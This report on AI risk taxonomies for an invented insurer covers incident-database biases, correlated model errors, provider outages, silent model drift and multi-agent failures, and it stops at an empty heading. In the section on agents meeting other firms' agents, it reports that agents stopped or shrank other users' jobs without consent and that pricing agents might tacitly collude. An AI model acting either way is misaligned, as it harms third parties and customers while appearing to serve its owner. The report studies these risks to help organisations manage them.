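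The counts also leave out some risks. Slattery and colleagues placed 1,506 of the 1,725 risks in a subdomain. The other 219 lacked the necessary detail or did not meet their definition of a risk. When they sorted the risks by cause, they found some descriptions too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", which could well refer to a systemic failure. If people tend to describe systemic failures vaguely, coding will drop more of them than of ordinary faults, and the count will understate how often they come up. The insurer can avoid this in its own check by rewriting a vague entry as a short scenario before coding it. For example, "loss of confidence in the firm" could become "newspapers report that the agent refused valid claims for a month, and customers leave".

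Laws and standards have a similar gap. Researchers at MIT and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a language model to rate an archive of AI governance documents against the same subdomains. The archive holds more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). That report also describes the pilot, for which the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which covers the archive as of 23 March 2026, the subdomains covered by the most documents include security weaknesses, robustness, privacy and transparency. Multi-agent risks are again near the bottom, along with AI welfare, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm.

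The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that most of the documents are in English and from the United States, and that many are only proposals. The language model also tends to find coverage where a document only uses governance vocabulary. On an older version of the map, the initiative adds that the model misinterprets "governance failure", so the high rank of that subdomain is unreliable. A systematic validation is still under way, and six documents are a small sample for choosing a model. But the known error makes coverage look too high, so it would not explain why multi-agent risks score so low. That low score probably holds for American documents, but it is weaker evidence about the rules a European insurer has to follow.

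A document can also mention a risk without requiring anybody to do anything about it. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies on 29 kinds of risk. A document got 0 for leaving the risk out, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The overall average was 0.64. Of the eight broad groups of risk, economic and systemic risks had the lowest average, at 0.30, and alignment and control had the highest, at 1.04. One person selected and scored the documents, so the exact averages deserve little weight, but the scale is useful. If it were adapted for risk registers, a row with a category but no control would get 1, whereas an ordinary coverage check would count that row as a success.

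### Comparing lists with what has gone wrong

Comparing a taxonomy with a reference set of incidents is less circular than comparing it with other taxonomies. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers warn about, what researchers worry about and what has happened.

Rao and colleagues took the developers' warnings from model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models. In July 2024 the hosting site Hugging Face had 461,181 model cards. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantial, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. Rao and colleagues catalogued 2,863 different risks from the rest. They took the researchers' view from the 2024 version of the MIT repository, which had 967 risks, and used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database as the record of real failures.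 The language model GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven domains. Its classifications matched human coding on 84% of a sample of 50 developer risks.

The table gives each domain's share of the entries in each source. The developers' column counts every mention of a risk, including text copied from one card to another.

| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
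|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' mentions fall in the remaining two domains, with 44% in discrimination and toxicity and 37% in the safety and failures of AI systems. Those domains make up 27% and 24% of incidents, so the developers' main worries are justified. The clearest gap is misuse. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents, but developers seldom mention misuse of any kind, perhaps because it depends on what other people do with a model. An insurer relying on its provider's model card would probably learn little about forged claims.

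The figures for socioeconomic harm are harder to interpret. Researchers devote 18% of their entries to it, but it accounts for only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers as forward-looking, since systemic harms take longer to appear and news reports are less likely to cover them. That may be right, but the comparison can't show whether journalists missed these harms or researchers overestimate them. It also measures how much emphasis researchers give a risk, rather than whether they cover it at all. If they published twenty more lists of fraud risks, the share for socioeconomic harm would fall even though no risk had been removed.

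*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the lists that companies keep. Companies that register with the US securities regulator must tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved, using the 24 subdomains. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

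Companies missed 33% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on the system, but 98% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the centralisation of power. Disclosure has improved since ChatGPT's release, and the overall share missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The share of harms to society missed has stayed above 95%.

A company may track a risk internally but leave it out of its filings because it would cost investors nothing. Even so, two findings should worry deployers. Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 24% of incidents where they had only deployed the AI system, compared with 58% where they had only provided it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which may not cover the risk that a provider changes a system without telling them. The insurer's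 faulty update is an example of this risk. Also, only 9% of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type the company had not disclosed beforehand led to disclosure afterwards.

Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with broader categories, and the companies' coverage improved although the filings were the same.

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Harms to society missed |
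|---|---|---|---|
| Same subdomain (24) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Because the taxonomy has only seven domains, a warning that a chatbot may give inaccurate answers also counts as a warning about damage to a country's news and public debate. A coverage figure therefore means little unless you know how broad the categories are. The insurer should check coverage at the level of detail at which it assigns controls, because a category that needs several different controls can look covered when most of them are missing.

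### Why a perfect score can miss rare failures

Huwyler's taxonomy of nine threat domains could classify each of 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between late May and mid-November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 of them (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain for 7 (5%), which leaves 9 for the other six domains. This is good evidence that the taxonomy can sort commonly reported incidents, but little evidence about how well it covers rare ones.

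First, a sample of 133 incidents is too small to show that the taxonomy covers rare failures. If 1% of all AI incidents fit none of its domains, the chance that a random sample of 133 contains none of them is 0.99^133, or about 26%. If the share is 0.1%, the chance is about 88%. Even if all 133 randomly sampled incidents fit a domain, Huwyler could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 2% of all incidents lack one, and that 2% could include the failures that cause most of the harm.

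The 133 incidents were not a random sample either. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a series of filters between a harm and its entry in a public database. Suppose an update makes the insurer's agent overpay for hail damage. Somebody has to detect the overpayments and recognise that AI caused them. Somebody must then make a record that survives, and it has to reach a person who is willing to report it. The database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of all cases got through each of these six filters, fewer than 2% would get through them all. (The half is only for illustration. Nobody knows the real rates.)

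A database can include rare failures if they are dramatic, but it will mostly miss slow, diffuse and systemic ones. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates. They expect it to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language, because nobody there has the money to sue and no journalist reports it.

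The databases add to this bias in several ways. The AI Incident Database depends on people sending in news articles, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that they submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, almost all from English-language reports. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that this database and another, the AIAAIC, define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gives the example of growing dependency in children who use AI, which rarely produces an event to report, and silent degradation is the equivalent for the insurer.

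Even when an incident database includes a harm, the number of entries is a poor guide to how often that harm occurs. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using company figures and surveys, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Entries therefore rose sixfold while the estimated harm rose by about two-thirds. The estimated number of conversations in which users raised these subjects tripled, so the risk in each one fell. The estimates rest on rough assumptions, chiefly that other chatbots resemble ChatGPT, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

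Public attention also affects the counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database: interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It presents under-reporting as probably by far the larger effect. A category with no incidents may therefore contain a risk that has never occurred, one that nobody noticed, or one that the press didn't cover.

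Common types also take up most of the entries. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, six subdomains hold about 76% of the incidents. A taxonomy that fitted only those six would score about 76% against this reference set, and improvements elsewhere would hardly change the score. To check coverage of rare failures, the manager should count the types of incident that have a category and examine each type that does not.

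### Estimating how much is still missing

The insurer's log avoids several of these filters, because an incident can be logged without interesting a journalist. Over the past year, staff have logged 60 incidents and sorted them into types. (These figures, like the insurer's others, are invented.) Six incidents are each the only one of their type. The manager can use these counts alone to estimate how likely the next incident is to be of a type not yet in the log.

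The method is the Good–Turing estimate. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom Good had worked on codebreaking during the Second World War. It divides the number of types that have occurred exactly once by the total number of incidents:

chance that the next incident is a new type ≈ 6 / 60 = 10%

This works because each incident in the log can stand in for the next one. Six of the 60 incidents are the only ones of their type, so each would have been a new type to someone who had seen only the other 59. That gives an estimated 10% chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet in the log.

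The algebra gives the same answer. If a type makes up a share p of all incidents, the chance that it is absent from the first N incidents and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)^N. Summing this over all types gives the chance that the next incident is of a new type. The chance that a type appears exactly once among the first N is Np(1 − p)^(N − 1). Summing that over all types gives the expected number of one-offs, and dividing by N gives the first sum with an exponent of N − 1 instead of N. With 60 incidents, the difference is small. The manager does not need to know how many types exist or what the missing ones are.

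The estimate assumes that incidents are independent and that the mix of types stays the same, but AI systems often violate both assumptions. A single faulty update can cause hundreds of overpayments, which are not independent incidents. When the provider replaces the model, the old log covers a system no longer in use, so the manager should start a new count. Chance also has a large effect on a count of only six one-offs, and the true figure could plausibly be 5% or 20%.

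The estimate also depends on what counts as one incident and what counts as one type. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and notes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. If the insurer logged a faulty update as 500 separate overpayments, the total would rise to 560 and the estimate would fall to about 1%, although nothing had become safer. The estimate would be zero if staff put every incident under "AI error", because there would be no one-offs, and 100% if they gave each incident its own type. The insurer has to set its rules before it counts and keep to them so that it can follow the estimate over time. If the figure stays near 10% after several hundred incidents, either the types are too narrow or the system keeps failing in new ways.

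The estimate also applies only to incidents that would be logged. If nobody notices that the agent has been overpaying for hail damage since the spring, those payments are not among the 60, and the 10% excludes them.

The 10% is also a poor guide to the risk of disaster, because Good–Turing estimates the chance of a new type of incident but not its severity. A letter sent in the wrong language counts as much as a month of wrong payments. A failure with a 2% chance of occurring in any year would, at 60 incidents a year, make up about one incident in 3,000, so it would add roughly 0.03 percentage points to the estimate. The rest would come from other types, most of them probably minor. The insurer could therefore reduce the figure from 10% to 2% by listing dozens of small faults and be no better prepared for the failure that could ruin it.

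## Failures that hit many organisations at once

The insurer logs only its own incidents. Suppose ten insurers each correctly estimate their chance of a disastrous AI failure at 2% a year. If the failures are independent, all ten will almost never fail in the same year. If the failures share a cause, all ten could fail together in 2% of years. The ten risk registers would look the same in both cases, because each records only one firm's chance of failing, not how the firms' failures are related.

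Many organisations can fail at once because they rely on the same supplier, because their different models make the same mistakes, or because their AI agents interfere with one another.

### Many customers, few suppliers

Under provider concentration, one company can disrupt a large part of a sector if its models go offline, change or disappear from sale.

On 23 November 2026, requests to Anthropic's Claude models began to fail unusually often. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), an outage tracker's page that quotes Anthropic's updates, reports that the problem lasted 1 hour 18 minutes. It affected at least five models, the chat service, a coding tool and the interface that connects other companies' software to the models. Anthropic deployed a fix after 18 minutes. The tracker noted that some users were reporting problems but does not give the number of people or companies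 affected.

This was a small event. Even if the insurer's provider had failed completely for that long, only about 650 claims would have piled up in an eight-hour day, and clerks could have cleared them by evening. But it affected several models at once, and the insurer's agent and checker use different models from the same provider. A similar outage could stop both, and switching to a third model from that provider might not help.

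The insurer's entry for outages also assumes that everyone else is working normally. For a longer outage, the insurer might plan to hire 50 temporary claims handlers from an agency that has 100. If nine other insurers have the same plan, each plan would pass a test at the firm that wrote it, but in an outage that stops all ten, the agency could supply only two. A plan to switch to another provider has the same weakness, since everyone's requests would arrive there at once.

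Automated switching could make the crowding worse. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each chose between two services with limited capacity. The agents had identical prompts and could not see one another's choices. Some groups saw a record showing that one service had just completed a request. When all nine agents then chose that service, the other went unused, and the group completed fewer jobs than it would have averaged if each agent had chosen at random with suitable odds. A group could complete at most eight jobs, and only if some agents acted differently from the rest.

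Silent degradation is even harder to notice when it affects a whole sector. If only the insurer's agent overpaid for hail damage, the risk manager could find the fault by comparing the insurer's average payment with its competitors' averages. If the competitors use the same model, their averages rise too and the comparison no longer reveals the fault. The losses also reach reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer that spread its business over ten insurers to avoid one large loss could still suffer one if all ten use the same model, because their losses would arrive together.

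If the provider withdraws a model, every customer gets the same deadline. Each has to choose a replacement, test it on old claims and rewrite the instructions for it, probably while competing with the others for the same specialists.

The supplier column in the insurer's register can miss the companies its suppliers rely on. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers through a single intermediary, OpenRouter. A firm that bought access this way could list two providers in its register and lose both to one fault at the intermediary. The insurer can ask its suppliers about such links, but only someone who can see several firms' arrangements, such as a financial supervisor, can count how many competitors depend on the same ones.

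### Different models, same mistakes

If every insurer used a different model, a failure at one provider could not disrupt them all. But using different models would do less to prevent wrong decisions if the models tend to be wrong about the same claims.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public ranking, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on a ranking run by Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests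 that models' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect of this on job applicants. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have had no interview, but with the language models about 20% had none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is due to error.

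Two agents that share a model give even less protection. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment with 6,000 two-agent missions. When both agents ran on the same small model, one failed 39.4% of missions and the other 37.2%. Independent agents with those rates would both fail on 14.6% of missions, but these agents both failed on 36.3%. When one agent ran on another vendor's model, both failed on 33.1%, more than double the rate expected from independent agents. One agent passed its work to the other, so some of the second agent's failures may have followed from the first's, but the overlap also appeared in arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work.

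The same problem affects forecasts. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents on one model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 questions with known outcomes, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. That figure probably overstates how alike these older models are, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so the same outcome enters every model's error. Two forecasters who answered every question with roughly 50% would have highly correlated errors even if their small deviations from 50% were random.

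*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed 11 of them. On average, two systems both passed or both failed in 74% of cases, modestly more than the 67% expected if they failed independently. Ordinary patients would probably produce fewer joint failures than these unusual ones. But when all seven systems failed, most of them usually made the same mistake, so a doctor who consulted a second system could easily have taken its agreement as confirmation.

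Comparing models two at a time can also understate the risk that all of them fail. Chen gave 330 maths problems to the 67 models, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the failures of each pair predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. For a sector with many insurers, the rate at which all models fail is more relevant than the average for pairs, because it is the share of cases in which no firm's model would be right.

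The main objection to such measurements is that errors can coincide because some questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest questions in an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data from both rankings and adjusted for the difficulty of each question. The excess correlation shrank greatly and became slightly negative for some pairs.

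Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so when all the models make the same mistake, the question looks hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost disappeared. It returned as they added other companies' models. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data whether the models on Helm are too alike or just face the same hard questions.

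For the insurer, this dispute affects the remedy more than the size of the risk. A claim that both models misjudge costs the same whether they erred because they are alike or because the claim is hard. But if difficulty is the main reason, a new checker won't help much, and the insurer would do better to send the hardest kinds of claim to a person.

### Calculating the effect of a shared cause

Engineers often describe dependence between failures with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the method to Fleming and notes that it is still the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508.

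Suppose two models each get a share p of claims wrong, and a fraction β of those errors has a cause that makes both models fail. Each model then fails from the shared cause with probability βp and for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p. Both fail if the shared cause occurs or if they happen to fail separately on the same claim:

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the coincidental part is (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.108%, nearly 11 times the 0.01% expected from independent models.

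The table applies the formula to the invented insurer's one million claims a year, assuming that its agent and checker each get 1% of them wrong.

| Fraction of errors with a shared cause (β) | Claims that both models get wrong each year |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 100 |
| 0.01 | 198 |
| 0.1 | 1,081 |
| 0.5 | 5,025 |
| 0.9 | 9,001 |

At β = 0.1, the shared cause accounts for 1,000 of the 1,081 claims, so eliminating every coincidental failure would reduce claims by less than a tenth.

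*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives typical β values of 0.01 to 0.1 for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. Two models from one provider probably share all three to some extent. Fitting the formula to the results in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives a β of about 0.95 for two agents on the same model and 0.88 for agents on different vendors' models. The models tested were small and failed more than a third of their missions, so β may be quite different for models that get 1% of claims wrong. A β of 0.1 still looks optimistic for an agent and a checker that read the same documents.

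Adding a third model and taking a majority vote does not necessarily solve this. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models extract hazard warnings from web pages about chemicals. On pages with more than one warning, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70. Voting therefore protected users from the weakest model without clearly improving on the best one. The software that counts the votes can also fail, and Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if it failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. Their test covered only nine chemicals, which is too few for precise estimates.

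They also point out that copies of the final agent cannot correct an error that all receive from an earlier step. This also applies across companies. If ten insurers use ten different models but buy the same software to scan invoices, a misread date reaches all ten models.

Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how similar in structure 38 models' answers to everyday prompts were by testing how well the answers compressed together, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Groups of five models chosen to be diverse on this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The insurer should probably still move its checker to another provider, because that would guard against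 many outages and faulty updates, but it should expect a smaller improvement on claims that both models misread.

Failures that hit many organisations at once don't fit easily into a single firm's taxonomy. An insurer can measure its own model's error rate and record it in its risk register, but neither its register nor a competitor's has a place for the errors their models share. To measure that overlap, both firms would have to run their models on the same claims and compare the results.

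### When agents meet other firms' agents

Firms can also suffer from failures that arise from interactions between AI agents rather than within any one firm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes between miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to work together; conflict, in which agents' goals clash; and collusion, in which agents cooperate to the detriment of others.

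All three failures could occur after a hailstorm. Suppose the agents of ten insurers try to book repairs at the same garages. If each agent holds places at several garages in case one falls through, the garages look full and drivers wait unnecessarily. If the agents can cancel one another's bookings, they may do so repeatedly. Later, when agents set prices for next year's policies, each may learn that prices stay high as long as nobody undercuts the others. Jo and colleagues mention this last possibility, that firms with similar pricing algorithms may sustain higher prices without intending to.

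In each case, every agent may be doing what its owner asked, so no firm finds a fault to record. Collusion could even look like a success to the insurer, whose profits rise while its customers overpay.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as in a claims system inside one firm. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, as the insurers and garages might on a booking platform. In open environments, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents. A claimant's personal AI assistant that contacts the insurer's agent directly would belong in this category.

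The insurer has less control at each successive tier. It can stop its own agent at any time, but on the platform it can only ask another insurer to stop theirs, or rely on the platform's rules. On the open internet, it may not know whom to ask. Reid and colleagues want deploying organisations to identify the tier of each system and recognise where their own control ends. The insurer could do this by adding a column to its register that names who can stop each interaction. An empty cell would show a risk that the insurer cannot control alone.

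Most of the evidence on these failures comes from simulations and scenarios. For example, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through a scenario of an electricity grid in which trading agents follow one another into the same trades or tacitly collude. Such scenarios show how a failure could happen but not how often it does.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measures miscoordination in 77 constructed scenarios where several users want something from a shared resource that cannot satisfy everybody. It compares a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user has a separate agent.

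In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget overnight. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message one another and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for a single agent. Larger teams also had more agents that did nothing. Among GPT-5.6-sol agents, the share that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. The group usually scored higher in runs where this happened, so a measure of total output would have hidden the harm to the affected users.

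Another set of scenarios involved a fully booked clinic, where the agents had to fit in urgent patients by rescheduling routine appointments. When each patient's information arrived in a single call, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded in 92.8% of cases and a single agent in 96.8%. When it arrived in pieces over several calls, the rates fell to 56.9% for teams and 92.6% for a single agent. More communication did not always help. Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), although teams without them could still share information through patient notes.

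In the scenarios with personal assistants, an agent could be sent a message and still act without having it in its working context. Groups shared a food order or a travel booking, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but the request had entered its working context before it placed the order in only 47% to 67%. From a log of sent messages alone, these failures would have looked like refusals to cooperate.

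Paliskara and colleagues found remedies, though few would transfer easily to rival companies. A team leader improved results when agents shared a computing budget, but ten insurers have no common manager. At the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, but no insurer can write the instructions for its competitors' agents. The remedy for missed messages looks more practical because a booking platform could impose something similar on every insurer. When the ordering system blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when the researchers only reran them.

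The experiments probably understate some of the difficulty of cooperation between firms. Their users had competing requests but could reach useful compromises, whereas insurers may gain from a competitor's failure. The experiments also did not test whether agents collude on prices. They are good evidence that capable agents can produce poor results together, but they do not measure how often this happens between real companies.

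### Whether sharing a model could be safer

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that it is less harmful for many firms to use the same model than critics suppose. They write mainly about hiring. One of their points is that discrimination and other problems may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm than when outcomes depend on many.

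Hedden and Raghavan also reject the claim that a shared algorithm must exclude more people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. This argument depends on a fixed number of jobs. It is weaker for insurance, because insurers can sell as many policies as they like to people who meet their standards. Someone whom one model wrongly rejects may find cover elsewhere if other insurers use different models, but not if they all use the same one. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result would change if applicants only had to meet a fixed standard.

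Accuracy can also matter more than variety. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms made the best hires when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models. Firms made the worst hires when they all used one randomly chosen model. The result is stronger evidence for using the best available models than for sharing one. If the best models from different companies share most of their mistakes, a sector loses less accuracy when all its firms use the same one.

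Suppose each of the ten insurers from the start of this section has a 2% chance of failing in any year. If failures are independent, at least one insurer fails in about 18% of years, but almost always alone. If all failures have the same cause, they occur in only 2% of years, but all ten insurers fail together. Either way, each insurer fails once every 50 years on average. Sharing a model therefore doesn't change the average cost unless ten failures together cost more than ten separate ones.

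Joint failures probably cost more than separate ones, because temporary staff run out and reinsurers face all the claims at once. Suppose a joint failure costs three times as much as ten separate failures. To be cheaper, the shared model would have to fail less than a third as often as each separate model, or in fewer than about 0.7% of years. A large provider with many customers and testers might achieve that, but none of these studies measures whether it does.

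The argument about fast repairs is strongest for outages. Customers notice within minutes that a service is down, and one repair by the provider helps them all. A faulty update that makes agents overpay for hail damage could go unnoticed for months, unless one insurer finds it and tells the provider or other insurers. The repair would stop new errors everywhere, but it would not recover money already paid. If ten insurers of this size each used the faulty update for one working week, they would together have 200,000 decisions to review.

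## Failures that spread or build up inside one organisation

A faulty update can cost a single insurer a great deal before anyone notices, because nothing visibly stops working. The same is true when one AI agent passes an error to another, or when clerks gradually forget how to do work an agent has taken over.

### Silent degradation

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) distinguishes three ways silent degradation can start: the provider updates the model without notice, the inputs change, or the prompts grow so long that the answers get worse. At the insurer, the inputs might change because more customers claim for electric cars, and the prompt might grow because staff add a rule after every complaint.

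Ordinary monitoring doesn't detect the change because it tracks whether the service responds, how quickly, and how often it returns an error message. A wrong payment looks the same as a right one on all three measures. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) compares this to "grey failure" in distributed computer systems, where a component neither fully works nor fully fails.

Errors can accumulate unnoticed inside an organisation. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update, it occasionally ignores this instruction. Customer satisfaction starts to fall, but nobody identifies the pattern until the fault is weeks old.

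Suppose an update raises the insurer's share of wrong payments from 0.5% to 3%, and each wrong payment costs £400. (These figures are invented too.) With 4,000 claims a day, wrong payments rise from 20 a day to 120. If nobody notices for 30 working days, the insurer makes 3,000 extra wrong payments and loses £1.2 million:

100 extra wrong payments × 30 days × £400 = £1.2 million

A delay of 30 days is plausible, because customers who receive too much rarely complain, and a clerk who glances at a few payments will probably see nothing odd when 97% are still right. Doctors had a similar difficulty with a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts an independent study of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the model missed two-thirds of cases. Doctors saw its alerts one patient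 at a time, so they could not judge how often it was wrong overall.

The insurer could find the fault much sooner if clerks checked 200 randomly chosen claims every day. They would normally find about one error, but about six after the update. The manager could investigate whenever the clerks find four or more. The table shows how well this rule would work if the share of wrong payments jumped to a new level and stayed there.

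| Share of payments that are wrong | Expected errors among 200 claims | Chance of an alarm each day | Average working days to an alarm | Extra loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (normal) | 1 | 2% | 53 (a false alarm) | None |
| 1% | 2 | 14% | 7 | £56,000 |
| 2% | 4 | 57% | 1.8 | £42,000 |
| 3% | 6 | 85% | 1.2 | £47,000 |

A small deterioration takes longer to find but costs less per day, so the insurer loses roughly £50,000 in each case, compared with £1.2 million without the check. It would also have to investigate about five false alarms a year. At ten minutes per claim, the check would take about 33 hours of work a day, enough to occupy four to five clerks.

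The clerks should work out the correct payment before they see the agent's answer. In an experiment Sánchez reviews, radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Among very experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

A random sample can still miss a fault that affects few claims. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong type of server. At the insurer, that share would be 32 claims a day, and the sample would contain one or two of them. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased the share of affected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline in quality, partly because the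 model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Providers can miss faults even with extensive testing. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a bug into its coding tool that made the model lose track of its earlier reasoning in sessions that users resumed after an hour's break. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic fixed it 15 days after release. The bug did not affect the interface that a business like the insurer would use, but a deployer can't assume that its provider will notice a decline first.

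### Watching for the provider's changes

The insurer could also try to detect the update itself. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine model providers disclose. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, but some also offer general names that they later point to newer models. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times. Only two of the nine publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to.

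The insurer should therefore ask for a fixed version by name, although this does not rule out every change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers also alter safety policies and the infrastructure that runs a model, without changing the address customers send requests to. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

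A cheap test can detect some of these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes repeatedly sending a model the single letter "x" and asking for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some services also return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over several requests. A difference too large to be chance suggests that the model or the system running it has changed. Hourly requests would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of one OpenAI model. The researchers monitored 189 model services for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes on 29 of them.

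Only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter return these probabilities, so the insurer may not be able to use the method. The test also can't show whether a change it detects made the answers worse. To find out, the insurer can run the agent on old claims with known answers and compare the results with earlier runs. *AI Assurance* calls continuous testing of this kind the only reliable defence against drift. But old claims would not reveal a problem with new kinds of claim, so the insurer would still need the daily sample.

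### Cascades between agents

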